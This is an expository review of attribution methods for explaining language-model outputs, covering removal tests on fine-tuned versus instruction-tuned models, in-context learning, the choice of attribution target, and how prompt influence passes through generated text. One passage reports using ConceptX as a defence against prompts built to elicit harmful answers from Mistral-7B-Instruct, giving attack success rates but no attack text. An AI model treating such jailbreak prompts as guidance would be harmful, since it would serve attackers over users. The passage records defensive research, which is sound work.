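Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did about as badly as random order on the fine-tuned model too, so instruction tuning can't explain their failure there. Two setup choices may have hurt them. Integrated Gradients ran with only five steps, which is probably too few. For both methods, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled each label's scores to the same overall length before subtracting them, so the resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness.

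### Damage that fine-tuning hides

The editor is a lot of machinery for a test that deletion could do in one line. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh justify it by measuring how unusual the altered texts are for each model. They computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is high when a model finds the wording improbable, and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. An altered text above the threshold counts as out-of-distribution. These are the percentages for SST-2 when the gradient norm chooses the tokens, averaged over replacement of 10% to 50% of them:

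| Replacement operator | Fine-tuned model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by the Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Rewriting by the GPT-J-6B editor | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Blocking attention to the token | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6 | 97.5 |

By this measure, masking makes almost every text abnormal for the instruct model and none abnormal for the fine-tuned one, although both models receive the same kind of broken sentence.

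Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trace the difference to fine-tuning. A base model learns what ordinary text looks like by being trained to predict the next word. Fine-tuning on sentiment rewards only the right label, so the model can lose some of its general knowledge of language without becoming less accurate. That knowledge makes a string of mask tokens improbable to the model. The two researchers cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to changes in style that don't affect the label. The instruct model did not go through this fine-tuning, so its predictions still depend on whether the text is well formed.

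Because each model's own likelihoods are used to detect broken text, a score near zero could mean either that broken text doesn't affect the fine-tuned model's labels or that its likelihoods no longer separate broken text from normal text. Removal tests would be safe only in the first case.

A second analysis suggests that the labels are affected too. For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods by how much masking they needed, and repeated this with seven ways of replacing tokens: three editors, deletion, the two special tokens and blocked attention. On the fine-tuned model, all seven gave similar rankings. On the instruct model, only the three editors agreed with one another. A developer who validated a method on the fine-tuned classifier would therefore see no sign that the way tokens were replaced mattered. The agreement among the editors may reflect a shared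 bias, though, since all three were trained the same way.

Deletion also damages the text by different amounts depending on which method picks the words. On the instruct model, deleting the words picked by the gradient norm made 19.9% of SST-2 texts out-of-distribution, compared with 32.8% for erasure, 77.4% for Integrated Gradients, 81.4% for KernelSHAP and 83.8% for gradient times input. The extra damage could therefore inflate the last three methods' scores in a deletion test on this model, even if the test compared them with random deletion.

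### How far the comparison supports the conclusion

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods are generally less effective on models that haven't been fine-tuned for the task. With the Pythia-1.4B editor, choosing edits at random flipped about as many labels on the instruct model as on the fine-tuned one (21.0% versus 22.5% on SST-2, and 30.0% versus 33.5% on IMDB). This suggests that the attribution scores were less useful on the instruct model, rather than its labels being harder to flip.

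The drop in that benefit is too large to be noise, but the order of methods on the instruct model may well be. With 200 texts, a flip rate of this size has a standard error of about three percentage points. On SST-2, erasure needed slightly less masking than the gradient norm (40.8% against 41.4%) but flipped fewer labels (29.5% against 34.5%), so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure.

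It's also unclear which difference between the models is responsible, because one was trained on the task and the other was instruction-tuned instead. Instruction tuning might make attributions less accurate, or task training might make them more accurate by teaching the model to rely on a few strong cues. The experiment didn't include an instruction-tuned model fine-tuned on the reviews or an untuned base model, either of which would help separate the two effects.

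Nobody knows, also, how well a perfect method would have scored. If the instruct model's label depends a little on each of many words, even an exactly correct ranking would barely beat random order. Searching for the smallest set of words that flips the label when rewritten would give an upper limit to compare the methods with. Without that limit, a 3.4-point advantage could mean either that the attribution scores are poor or that even a perfect method would have done little better.

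### Seven models instead of one

No published experiment seems to repeat the two-version comparison at a larger scale. The closest is *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tested seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned. It compared an attention score with a gradient score on 500 examples each from SST-2, IMDB, AG-News and e-SNLI.

Their test keeps the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest and removes the rest. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original prediction, $x^r$ the text with only the top tokens left and $\emptyset$ an empty text inside the same prompt, then the share of the prediction that survives is

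$$\frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

In their example, a model gives a review a score of 0.78 for "positive". Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty review gives 0.50, so 79% of the signal survives. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution method beats, and 50% means it is no better than chance. Here are the win rates under deletion for four of the models, on the three datasets that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also used:

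| Model | SST-2, attention | SST-2, gradient | IMDB, attention | IMDB, gradient | AG-News, attention | AG-News, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 42.6 | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 56.0 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 53.2 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 | 62.2 | 55.1 |

Across all seven models and four datasets, 18 of the 56 win rates under deletion were below 50%, and 14 of those were for the gradient score. In such cases, the gradient score tended to be highest for words like "a" at the start of the sentence rather than for the adjectives.

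These results support the worry that attribution often fails on prompted models, but they don't suggest a general rule. Both scores did very well for Qwen on IMDB and poorly for the base version of Llama 3.1. Yet the same base model had the study's highest win rate, 97.2%, for the gradient on e-SNLI. Models vary so much that a single 2-billion-parameter Gemma can't represent instruction-tuned models in general. Basu and Chakraborty advise practitioners to check faithfulness on their own combination of model and data.

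The win rates also don't isolate the effect of task training, because the study doesn't include a fine-tuned version of each model. The test removes 80% of the text, which leaves only a handful of words from an SST-2 sentence, whereas a long IMDB review can keep about 100 tokens, enough for several complete opinions. Random sets are cut by the same amount, so the comparison is fair on average, but the model is still classifying fragments.

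### Finding the example that settles the rule

Chat models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Attribution methods then have to find the example from which the model learned the rule, as well as the relevant words in the question. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built prompts in which one example is decisive.

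In one task, most of the examples turn two letters into four, which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example turns three letters into five, which rules out doubling. The model then has to say what one letter becomes. When it correctly answers three letters, an attribution method succeeds if it gives that single example one of the two highest scores. Ye and colleagues accepted the top two because that example is informative only alongside at least one other. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

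Ye and colleagues tested five tasks of this kind, plus a simple lookup task, on six base models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned nearly all of the models on each task so the models could solve it. Erasure, which removed whole examples by blocking attention to them, generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually ranked first and Integrated Gradients ranked last on every task. This order matches what Bastings and colleagues found for the gradient norm on BERT, and the fine-tuned Gemma results. On three of the tasks, however, no method worked well.

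Erasure's failures have an interesting cause. A prompt without the decisive example is ambiguous, so one might expect the model to guess. Ye and colleagues removed the example for Gemma-2-2B and found that the model usually fell back on the same rule:

| Task: rule A or rule B | Correct without the example when A is right | Correct without it when B is right | Erasure, top-two success |
|---|---|---|---|
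| Pick a letter by position, or pick the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% |
| Judge by the verb, or by the object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Judge by the verb's form, or by the first word | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |
| Judge by an adjective, or by capital letters | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% |

Each rule was correct in half of the prompts. If the model always defaults to rule A without the decisive example, removing that example changes nothing in the half where A is correct, so erasure has no effect to measure there. If erasure always succeeded in the other half and performed at chance in this half, its success rate would be about 60%, close to its rates on the three tasks where the model almost always defaulted to one rule. The last task fits this explanation less well, because the model defaulted to one rule less consistently but erasure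 did no better.

Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of attribution, but it seems to be at least as much a flaw in the answer key. If the model would have given the same answer without the example, a faithful method shouldn't be expected to score that example highly. The person who wrote the prompt knows that the rule is undetermined without the example, but the model's output may not depend on it. Planted shortcuts avoid this problem if researchers first verify that the model fails without them, as Bastings and colleagues did in their experiments.

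The gradient methods tended to get worse as the models got larger. Asking the model directly which example had helped most worked better in larger models, particularly on the lookup and letter-picking tasks. But asking directly worked less well as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, while the gradient methods held steady or improved for Gemma-2-2B.

The study has only one test relevant to the effect of instruction tuning. Ye and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, reason step by step through the letter-counting task before answering. The gradient norm put the decisive example in the top two 37.6% of the time, and erasure did so 17.4% of the time, slightly below chance. All the methods did worse than in the main experiments. But the model's written reasoning received 82% of erasure's total attribution, so this test brings back the confound that a one-token answer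 removes. In a separate check, base models without task training showed much the same trends across methods as the fine-tuned ones, which is mild evidence against the idea that task training alone determines which method works.

### Making the altered input normal

All of these tests give the model an input that nobody would write. Researchers have proposed three remedies, which differ in whether they change the text or the model.

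Fluent rewriting changes only the text, so auditors can test a deployed model exactly as its users have it. But a rewrite meant to flip the label does more than remove a word. If the editor replaces "funny" with "tedious", the text loses a reason for "positive" and gains a reason for "negative". The editor can also put "tedious" where a neutral word stood, which may be how edits at randomly chosen positions flipped a fifth of the SST-2 labels. So the method measures whether edits at certain positions can change the label, which is related to what the original words contributed but not identical to it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may flip labels by exploiting shortcuts in the model, and that rewriting long texts takes a lot of computation.

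Basu and Chakraborty use a replacement method that needs less computation. They fill the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that indicate a label. In their own example, the review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which has ordinary words and the right length but is still nonsense, although they describe the result as in-distribution.

The second remedy is to fine-tune the model on altered texts until they no longer disturb it, as in F-Fidelity, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues. Basu and Chakraborty object that this takes hours for each dataset and that it evaluates a model that has learned to cope with altered text instead of the one in use. The Gemma results make the second objection more serious, because the task-trained model was unharmed by altered text, by the likelihood measure, but also had far more useful attributions. Fine-tuning a chat model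 to make the test valid could likewise improve the test result in a way that wouldn't apply to the original model.

The third is to train a model on incomplete text from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present such a model, Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs. They consider an attribution faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input (agreement) and the model's training covered that kind of change (validity). They argue that ordinary removal tests on language models fail the validity condition because training on next-word prediction doesn't normally include text with gaps.

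Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 for each text, replaces each token with a mask with probability $t$, and teaches the model to recover the missing tokens. The model therefore learns that a mask means "no information at this position". A token's attribution is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token. This is a form of erasure that uses a replacement the model was trained on.

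However, familiar masks don't guarantee agreement. In the capped review from earlier, removing "funny" or "moving" alone lowers the score by 1, but removing both lowers it by 3. Adding the two individual scores predicts a drop of only 2 because it misses the interaction between the words, even though this toy model handles missing words perfectly. Training on masks can remove the error caused by strange inputs, but not the error caused by summarising an interaction with one number per word.

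| Remedy | Does it change the model under test? | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewriting | No | Training an editor for each dataset | Adds contrary evidence as well as removing words |
| Fine-tuning on altered text | Yes | Hours of training for each dataset | May change the attributions it is meant to test |
| Masking throughout pretraining | Requires a purpose-built model | Training a language model from scratch | Cannot be applied to existing chat models |

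Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is the company's own assessment, and it covers the whole design, which also routes predictions through labelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues think masking during fine-tuning can give existing models some of the same benefit, though with weaker guarantees. For someone who has to explain a chat model already in use, fluent rewriting is the only one of the three methods that tests that model on readable text.

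## When the answer is many tokens long, what is being explained?

When a chat model answers with a single label, the attribution target is that label's score. Ordinary answers run to hundreds of tokens, so the target might be the score of a single token, the gap between that token's score and an alternative's, the log-probability of the whole answer, or the similarity in meaning between the original answer and a new one. The same prompt words can rank quite differently depending on the target.

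Suppose a prompt contains a ferry timetable and the request "Kindly tell me when the last boat leaves on Sunday". The model writes 300 tokens, mostly about tickets, parking and check-in, and one token, "seven", gives the hour.

### A single token

The narrowest target is the score of "seven", given the prompt and the words before it. Even this comes in three versions. Write $z_v$ for the logit of each token $v$ in the vocabulary and $p_v$ for its probability. For the token of interest, $a$,

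$$\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

An analyst can explain $z_a$, $\log p_a$ or $p_a$. The logit $z_a$ does not include the competing tokens' logits. In the earlier example, two options had logits of 2 and 0, and the first had a probability of 88%. If deleting a word lowers both logits by 1, the first option's logit drops to 1 but its probability is still 88%. Erasure then gives the word a score of 1 if the target is the logit and 0 if it is the log-probability.

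Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters. The main test model was OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. It answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public set of factual questions, in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen scored the prompt tokens with Integrated Gradients for each version of the target, then compared the resulting rankings.

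| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The model, the questions and the explained tokens were the same throughout, yet roughly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Nguyen traces the differences to the gradients:

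$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla z_a - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v \qquad\qquad \nabla p_a = p_a \nabla \log p_a$$

The second equation limits how far the result generalises. At any one input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability point in the same direction and differ only in length, so gradient norm and gradient times input rank the tokens identically for both. Erasure does too, because the deletion that lowers the probability most also lowers the log-probability most. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.47, arises because Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path, and the probability target gives little weight to the parts of the path where the token is still unlikely. But the choice between logit and log-probability can change the ranking under any of these methods.

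### One token rather than another

The score a model gives a single token reflects several decisions. To continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the model has to choose a verb that ends in "-ing" and describes something dogs do and people want stopped. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) found that methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest attribution score to the word just before the prediction. In this example that word is "from", which explains little beyond the verb form.

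Contrastive explanations show why the model chose the target token $a$ rather than a foil $b$. They attribute the difference $f_a - f_b$ between the model's outputs for the two tokens, the same subtraction as in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's contrastive scores for labels. Anything that supports both tokens equally cancels out. In "stop the dog from barking", the word "from" calls for an "-ing" verb but doesn't make "barking" more likely than "crying", so it loses most of its credit. The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

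A contrast also gives the same result with logits or log-probabilities. Both tokens share a normalising sum, so $\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), neither of which is instruction-tuned. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical "Many teenagers were helping herself". For each pair, a rule marked the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers", and they checked whether an attribution method ranked it highly. Averaged over 12 sets of such pairs, contrastive scores matched the marked words better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the gain was larger when the marked word was farther from the prediction.

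Agreement with a grammar rule is a form of plausibility, though. "Many" and "were" also indicate a plural, and a model that relied on those words would also write "themselves". A faithful method would then score "Many" above "teenagers" and do worse on the test.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Across 4,000 guesses, accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Making erasure contrastive raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains were small, and when GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, which is the case that matters most for debugging, students with contrastive explanations guessed correctly 52% of the time, close to chance.

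In a long answer, someone has to choose both the token to explain and the foil. This is easy when the answer contains a known mistake. If the last Sunday boat actually leaves at five, the obvious question is why the model wrote "seven" rather than "five". The choice is much harder when a user wants to know where an answer came from, because each of the 300 positions has tens of thousands of possible foils.

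### The probability of the whole answer

Explaining the whole answer avoids having to pick a token. The standard target is the answer's log-probability, $\log p(y \mid x)$, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its $M$ tokens. To score a prompt word, erasure deletes it and recalculates the log-probability of the original answer, without having the model write a new one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by $M$ to get an average per token. Captum, an open-source attribution library, uses the sum itself, according to the paper's 2024 version. For any one answer, $M$ is constant, so both versions rank the prompt words in the same order.

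The weakness of this target is that it counts every token equally. Suppose that deleting "Sunday" from the ferry prompt lowers the log-probability of "seven" by 4.0, which leaves it with 1.8% of its earlier probability. The log-probability of each of the other 299 tokens falls by 0.02, which lowers its probability by about 2%. Those small changes add up to 5.98, about 60% of the total of 9.98, so they outweigh the one change that matters.

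"Sunday" still gets a high score. But suppose deleting "Kindly" makes the answer's polite style slightly less likely throughout, lowering each of the 300 tokens by 0.04.

| Deleted word | Fall for "seven" | Fall for each other token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 4.0 | 0.02 | 9.98 | 0.033 |
| Kindly | 0.04 | 0.04 | 12.00 | 0.040 |

"Kindly" now ranks above "Sunday". This is correct in that "Kindly" did more to make this exact wording likely, but it would mislead a user who wants to know where the hour came from. Averaging leaves the order unchanged. If the target is "seven" alone, "Sunday" scores a hundred times as much as "Kindly", but to choose that target the analyst must already know which token matters. In real answers, the changes vary in size and some are positive, so they partly cancel.

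### Similarity between the old and new answers

The log-probability target also counts a paraphrase, such as "the final sailing is at 7 pm", as a different answer. Many commercial models return only text, so there are no probabilities to add up.

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, handles both problems with what they call scalarizers, functions that turn an answer into a number. Their text-only scalarizers let the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and compare it with the original answer $y$:

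$$f(x_{\neg i}) = \text{similarity}\big(\text{new answer to } x_{\neg i},\; y\big)$$

One version compares the original answer with the new one by taking the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, vectors meant to capture a text's meaning. A second, BERTScore, compares them using BERT. A third, BARTScore, is the probability that a separate language model would produce the original answer after reading the new one. A fourth calculates the same probability with a model trained for summarising. The last uses a classifier to estimate whether the original answer implies the new one.

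Their illustration uses a passage about the singer Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the model replies that the information is "not in the context", and the similarity is 0.01. Without the words "and raised", it answers that she was born in Houston. The similarity is then only 0.4, although this reply answers the question just as well, so the scalarizer still penalises a change the user wouldn't care about.

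MExGen first scores whole sentences and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, to keep the number of model runs manageable. It can score these units by erasure, by a version of LIME called C-LIME that removes only a few units at a time, or by a version of Shapley values called L-SHAP that is limited to neighbouring units.

The choice of scalarizer affects the ranking about as much as the choice between logit and probability did in Nguyen's work. For DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the log-probability rankings correlated with the text-only rankings at 0.43 to 0.58, while the text-only rankings correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95. For Flan-T5-Large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters, the corresponding ranges were 0.44 to 0.47 and 0.77 to 0.89.

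Part of the gap probably arises because a small change to the input can leave a new answer untouched or alter much of it. Suppose the model always writes the most likely token, and deleting a word lowers the probability of "seven" from 0.9 to 0.6. The log-probability falls by 0.41, but the model still writes "seven", so if nothing else changes, the text-only score is zero. If a deletion does change an early word, everything after it can change too, because the model chooses each word based on those it has already written.

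To test the attributions, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the target fell. The area under this curve is larger for a better ranking. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on two sets of news articles to summarise and one set of questions about short passages:

| Method | XSUM summaries | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | SQuAD questions |
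|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen with C-LIME | 22.4 | 26.4 | 56.4 |
| MExGen with L-SHAP | 22.2 | 26.3 | 57.0 |
| MExGen with erasure | 22.1 | 26.1 | 54.9 |
| PartitionSHAP | 20.2 | 22.1 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP is the standard text method in a popular Shapley-value library. MExGen beat it on all three datasets and in seven of the study's eight combinations of model and dataset. MExGen with plain erasure did almost as well as the more elaborate versions, so most of the advantage probably comes from how MExGen divides the text.

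However, this comparison used the same scalarizer as both target and test. It shows that MExGen finds the text that moves the chosen number, but not that the number was the right one to choose. When the researchers mixed targets and tests on DistilBART, attributions usually did best on the scalarizer they were computed for. Attributions computed for log-probability did well on every test, and the researchers recommend log-probability whenever it is available.

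The choice of target can also change how far one method outscores another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, an IBM chat model, to rank the parts of XSUM articles by their importance to its own summary. When log-probability was both the quantity explained and the measure used to test the rankings, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. With BARTScore instead, the scores were 15.4 and 12.4, so C-LIME's lead shrank from about 100% to about 24%.

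In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought that the text-only BERTScore heatmaps better explained how a summary came about, while 35% chose the log-probability heatmaps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perceptions rather than fidelity, so this is evidence about plausibility.

### Similarity to something else

Once the target is a similarity, the answer can be compared with any text, not only the original answer. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, use this in a method called ConceptX. For a set $S$ of prompt words left in place, the target is

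$$v(S) = \cos\big(\text{Emb}(\text{answer to } S),\; \text{Emb}(t)\big)$$

where Emb is a sentence-embedding model. The comparison text $t$ can be the original answer, a reference text or the name of an aspect, such as "harmful". ConceptX estimates each word's contribution over random sets $S$, much as Shapley values do. It scores only content words and can delete the words outside $S$, replace them with neutral ones or replace them with antonyms.

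One test used 240 prompts that ended in "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and tended to draw stereotyped answers from three instruction-tuned models. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, a Shapley-style method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when it scored words against the aspect "woman" or "man" as when it scored them against the original answer.

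This is weaker evidence than it looks. ConceptX never scores words such as "you" or "a", so the gender word is ranked against fewer words than under TokenSHAP. Amara and colleagues also point out that not every answer is strongly biased. When the gender word had little effect on the answer, a faithful method should rank it low, but this test would count the low rank as a miss.

In two other tests, naming an aspect made the results worse. Both tests removed the top-scoring word from the input. The first used film-review sentences and measured the change in sentiment. The second used prompts designed to get harmful answers out of Mistral-7B-Instruct and counted how often the prompts still worked. The ConceptX rows here use neutral replacements and differ only in the target.

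| Word chosen by | Sentiment change, Gemma-3-4B (higher is better) | Sentiment change, Mistral-7B (higher is better) | Attack success, Mistral-7B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptX, original answer as target | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.281 |
| ConceptX, aspect as target | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.312 |
| Random choice | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.383 |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time. The best ConceptX version, which deletes words during scoring and uses the original answer as its target, reduced this to 24.2%. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly did slightly better, at 22.3%.

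Amara and colleagues attribute TokenSHAP's lead on Gemma to words such as "not", "no" and "without", which Gemma relied on and ConceptX ignores because it scores only content words. The sentiment columns also need some caution. A separate classifier measured the change, so the columns show whether the method found a word that carries sentiment, which may not be the word that Gemma or Mistral used.

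Similarity scores don't solve the ferry problem either. Two 300-token answers that differ only in whether they say "seven" or "five" would probably have nearly identical embeddings, so deleting "Sunday" would barely change the score. A short reference text such as "the boat leaves at seven" might help, but only if the analyst knew to ask about the hour.

### The Attribution Contract

With so many possible targets, a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its maker says which one it used. Nguyen, who works at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, proposes that researchers state five things with every attribution and calls the list an Attribution Contract:

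- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what the method holds fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive credit

To hold a token fixed means that the model still reads it but the attribution method doesn't vary it.

Nguyen's example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. The model writes "Le chien est noir". At least three contracts are available for the same model, prompt and answer:

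| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Features that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Span-level | Log-probability of the whole French sentence | The whole French sentence | The prompt |

Under the local contract, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely, while under the prompt-conditioned contract it goes to "black". Both maps are correct. A diffusion model such as Steerling-8B fills in a text over many rounds, so the rounds could also be the features.

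The contract also determines what counts as a fair test. A removal test should alter only the features that can receive credit, keep the fixed parts unchanged and measure the change in the stated score. For example, a test of a span-level attribution should rescore the original answer, because letting the model write a new one tests a different contract.

Knowing that a heatmap came from Captum isn't enough to interpret it. Nguyen says that Captum typically explains the next token and gives credit to both the prompt and the generated prefix, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe Captum's version of LIME as explaining the log-probability of the whole answer.

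Stating a contract makes clear what the scores are supposed to describe, but it doesn't make them accurate. It also doesn't help anyone choose a contract, and Nguyen leaves that choice to the application.

### Mistaking the prefix's share for the prompt's

The most consequential item in the contract may be which features can receive credit. Under the local next-token contract, Nguyen added up the absolute scores for each part of OLMoE's input and averaged them over the 120 questions:

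| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Template tokens mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Much of their attribution fell on the first token of the text, which attracts a lot of attention in many models despite carrying no content. Of the attribution outside the template, 45% fell on the generated prefix and 39% on the question.

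Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating the credit given to generated words as evidence that the prompt contributed little. Suppose a model puts a false claim into a summary, and the heatmap for the false word is bright over the preceding words of the summary and dim over the source document. A developer might decide that the document had nothing to do with the error and start adjusting how the model picks its words. But the heatmap shows only what made that word likely once the preceding words of the summary were in place. A confusing passage in the document might still have caused the error, and finding it requires a contract in which only the document can receive credit.

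Even that contract gives only part of the prompt's influence, because the prompt also shaped the earlier words that the method now holds fixed.

Holding the prefix fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as the totals. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.63, and the top five tokens overlapped by 56%. This result again depends on Integrated Gradients, which starts with the prefix blanked out and restores it along with the prompt if the prefix can receive credit, but keeps it present from the start if it is fixed. Single-token erasure and gradient times input already leave everything else in place, so with those methods, fixing the prefix would only remove its scores and would not change the order of the prompt tokens.

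The 29% figure shouldn't be treated as typical of chat models either. It comes from one attribution method, one model and answers of at most 16 tokens, and Nguyen limits the claim to short question answering. The scores also didn't reliably satisfy completeness on this model, which makes any percentage less certain. In a 300-token answer, most tokens follow far more generated text, so the prefix's share could well be larger, but the experiment didn't test that.

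A contrastive target might reduce the problem. In "the last boat leaves at seven", the word "at" makes any hour likely, so it would get credit when the target is "seven" but little when the target is "seven" rather than "five". A larger share of the credit would then go to the timetable and "Sunday".

### Graphs of internal features

Anthropic's attribution graphs extend attribution to the inside of the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues approximated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, with features that people can often interpret, such as one that is active for text about Texas. They then traced how input tokens activate features, how features activate one another and how features raise the logit of an output token. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for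 Texas to "Austin". A graph gives much more detail than a heatmap, but it still explains only one output token and treats the words already written as input. Explaining the whole ferry answer would take 300 graphs.

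## How does a prompt's influence pass through the model's own earlier words?

If a prompt word changes the third word of a chat model's answer, the model generates every later word from a different text. Through this autoregressive feedback, which a one-label classifier lacks, a prompt word can determine a token hundreds of positions later, even if changing the prompt word would not affect that token when the text in between is held fixed.

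### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a prompt word on a later token is the change in that token's probability when we delete the word but keep the generated prefix fixed. The total effect is the change when we delete the word and let the model regenerate its answer.

Suppose the ferry answer has only two tokens. With "Sunday" in the prompt, the model's first token is "weekend" 90% of the time. Without "Sunday", the first token is "weekend" 10% of the time and "weekday" otherwise. The second token, the hour, depends only on the first token and not directly on the prompt. It is "seven" 90% of the time after "weekend" and 10% of the time after "weekday".

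If "weekend" stays fixed, deleting "Sunday" does nothing to "seven", so the direct effect is 0. If the model writes afresh, it can reach "seven" through either first token:

$$P(\text{seven} \mid \text{with Sunday}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

$$P(\text{seven} \mid \text{without Sunday}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

| Probability of | With "Sunday" | Without it | Change |
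|---|---|---|---|
| "weekend" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "seven", with "weekend" fixed (direct effect) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "seven", written afresh (total effect) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| The exact answer "weekend seven" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The log-probability of the whole answer does give "Sunday" credit, since removing the word lowers it from −0.21 to −2.41, a drop of 2.20. That drop comes entirely from "weekend", not from "seven". It would be the same even if the hour didn't depend on "weekend", so this target can't show whether "Sunday" influenced the hour.

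### Credit that stops at the reasoning

The gap between the two effects matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how these steps affect AttnLRP, an ordinary attribution method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network. They gave Qwen-3 8B, an open chat model, a long text with several key facts scattered through it, and used AttnLRP to trace its correct answers back.

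As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The method also got worse at ranking the prompt tokens. Pan and colleagues found that the share of key prompt tokens scoring in the top 10% of all prompt tokens fell from 26% to below 10%. So throwing away the reasoning's scores and rescaling the rest wouldn't fix the heatmap.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to pass the reasoning's share of the credit back to the prompt.

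### A graph of sentences

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE can use any attribution method that explains one step of generation, such as erasure or Integrated Gradients. Its graph has a node for each token of the prompt and the answer, though in practice Walker and Ewetz work with whole sentences to save computation. Arrows run only from earlier text to later generated text.

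1. For each generated sentence, use the chosen method to score all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences.
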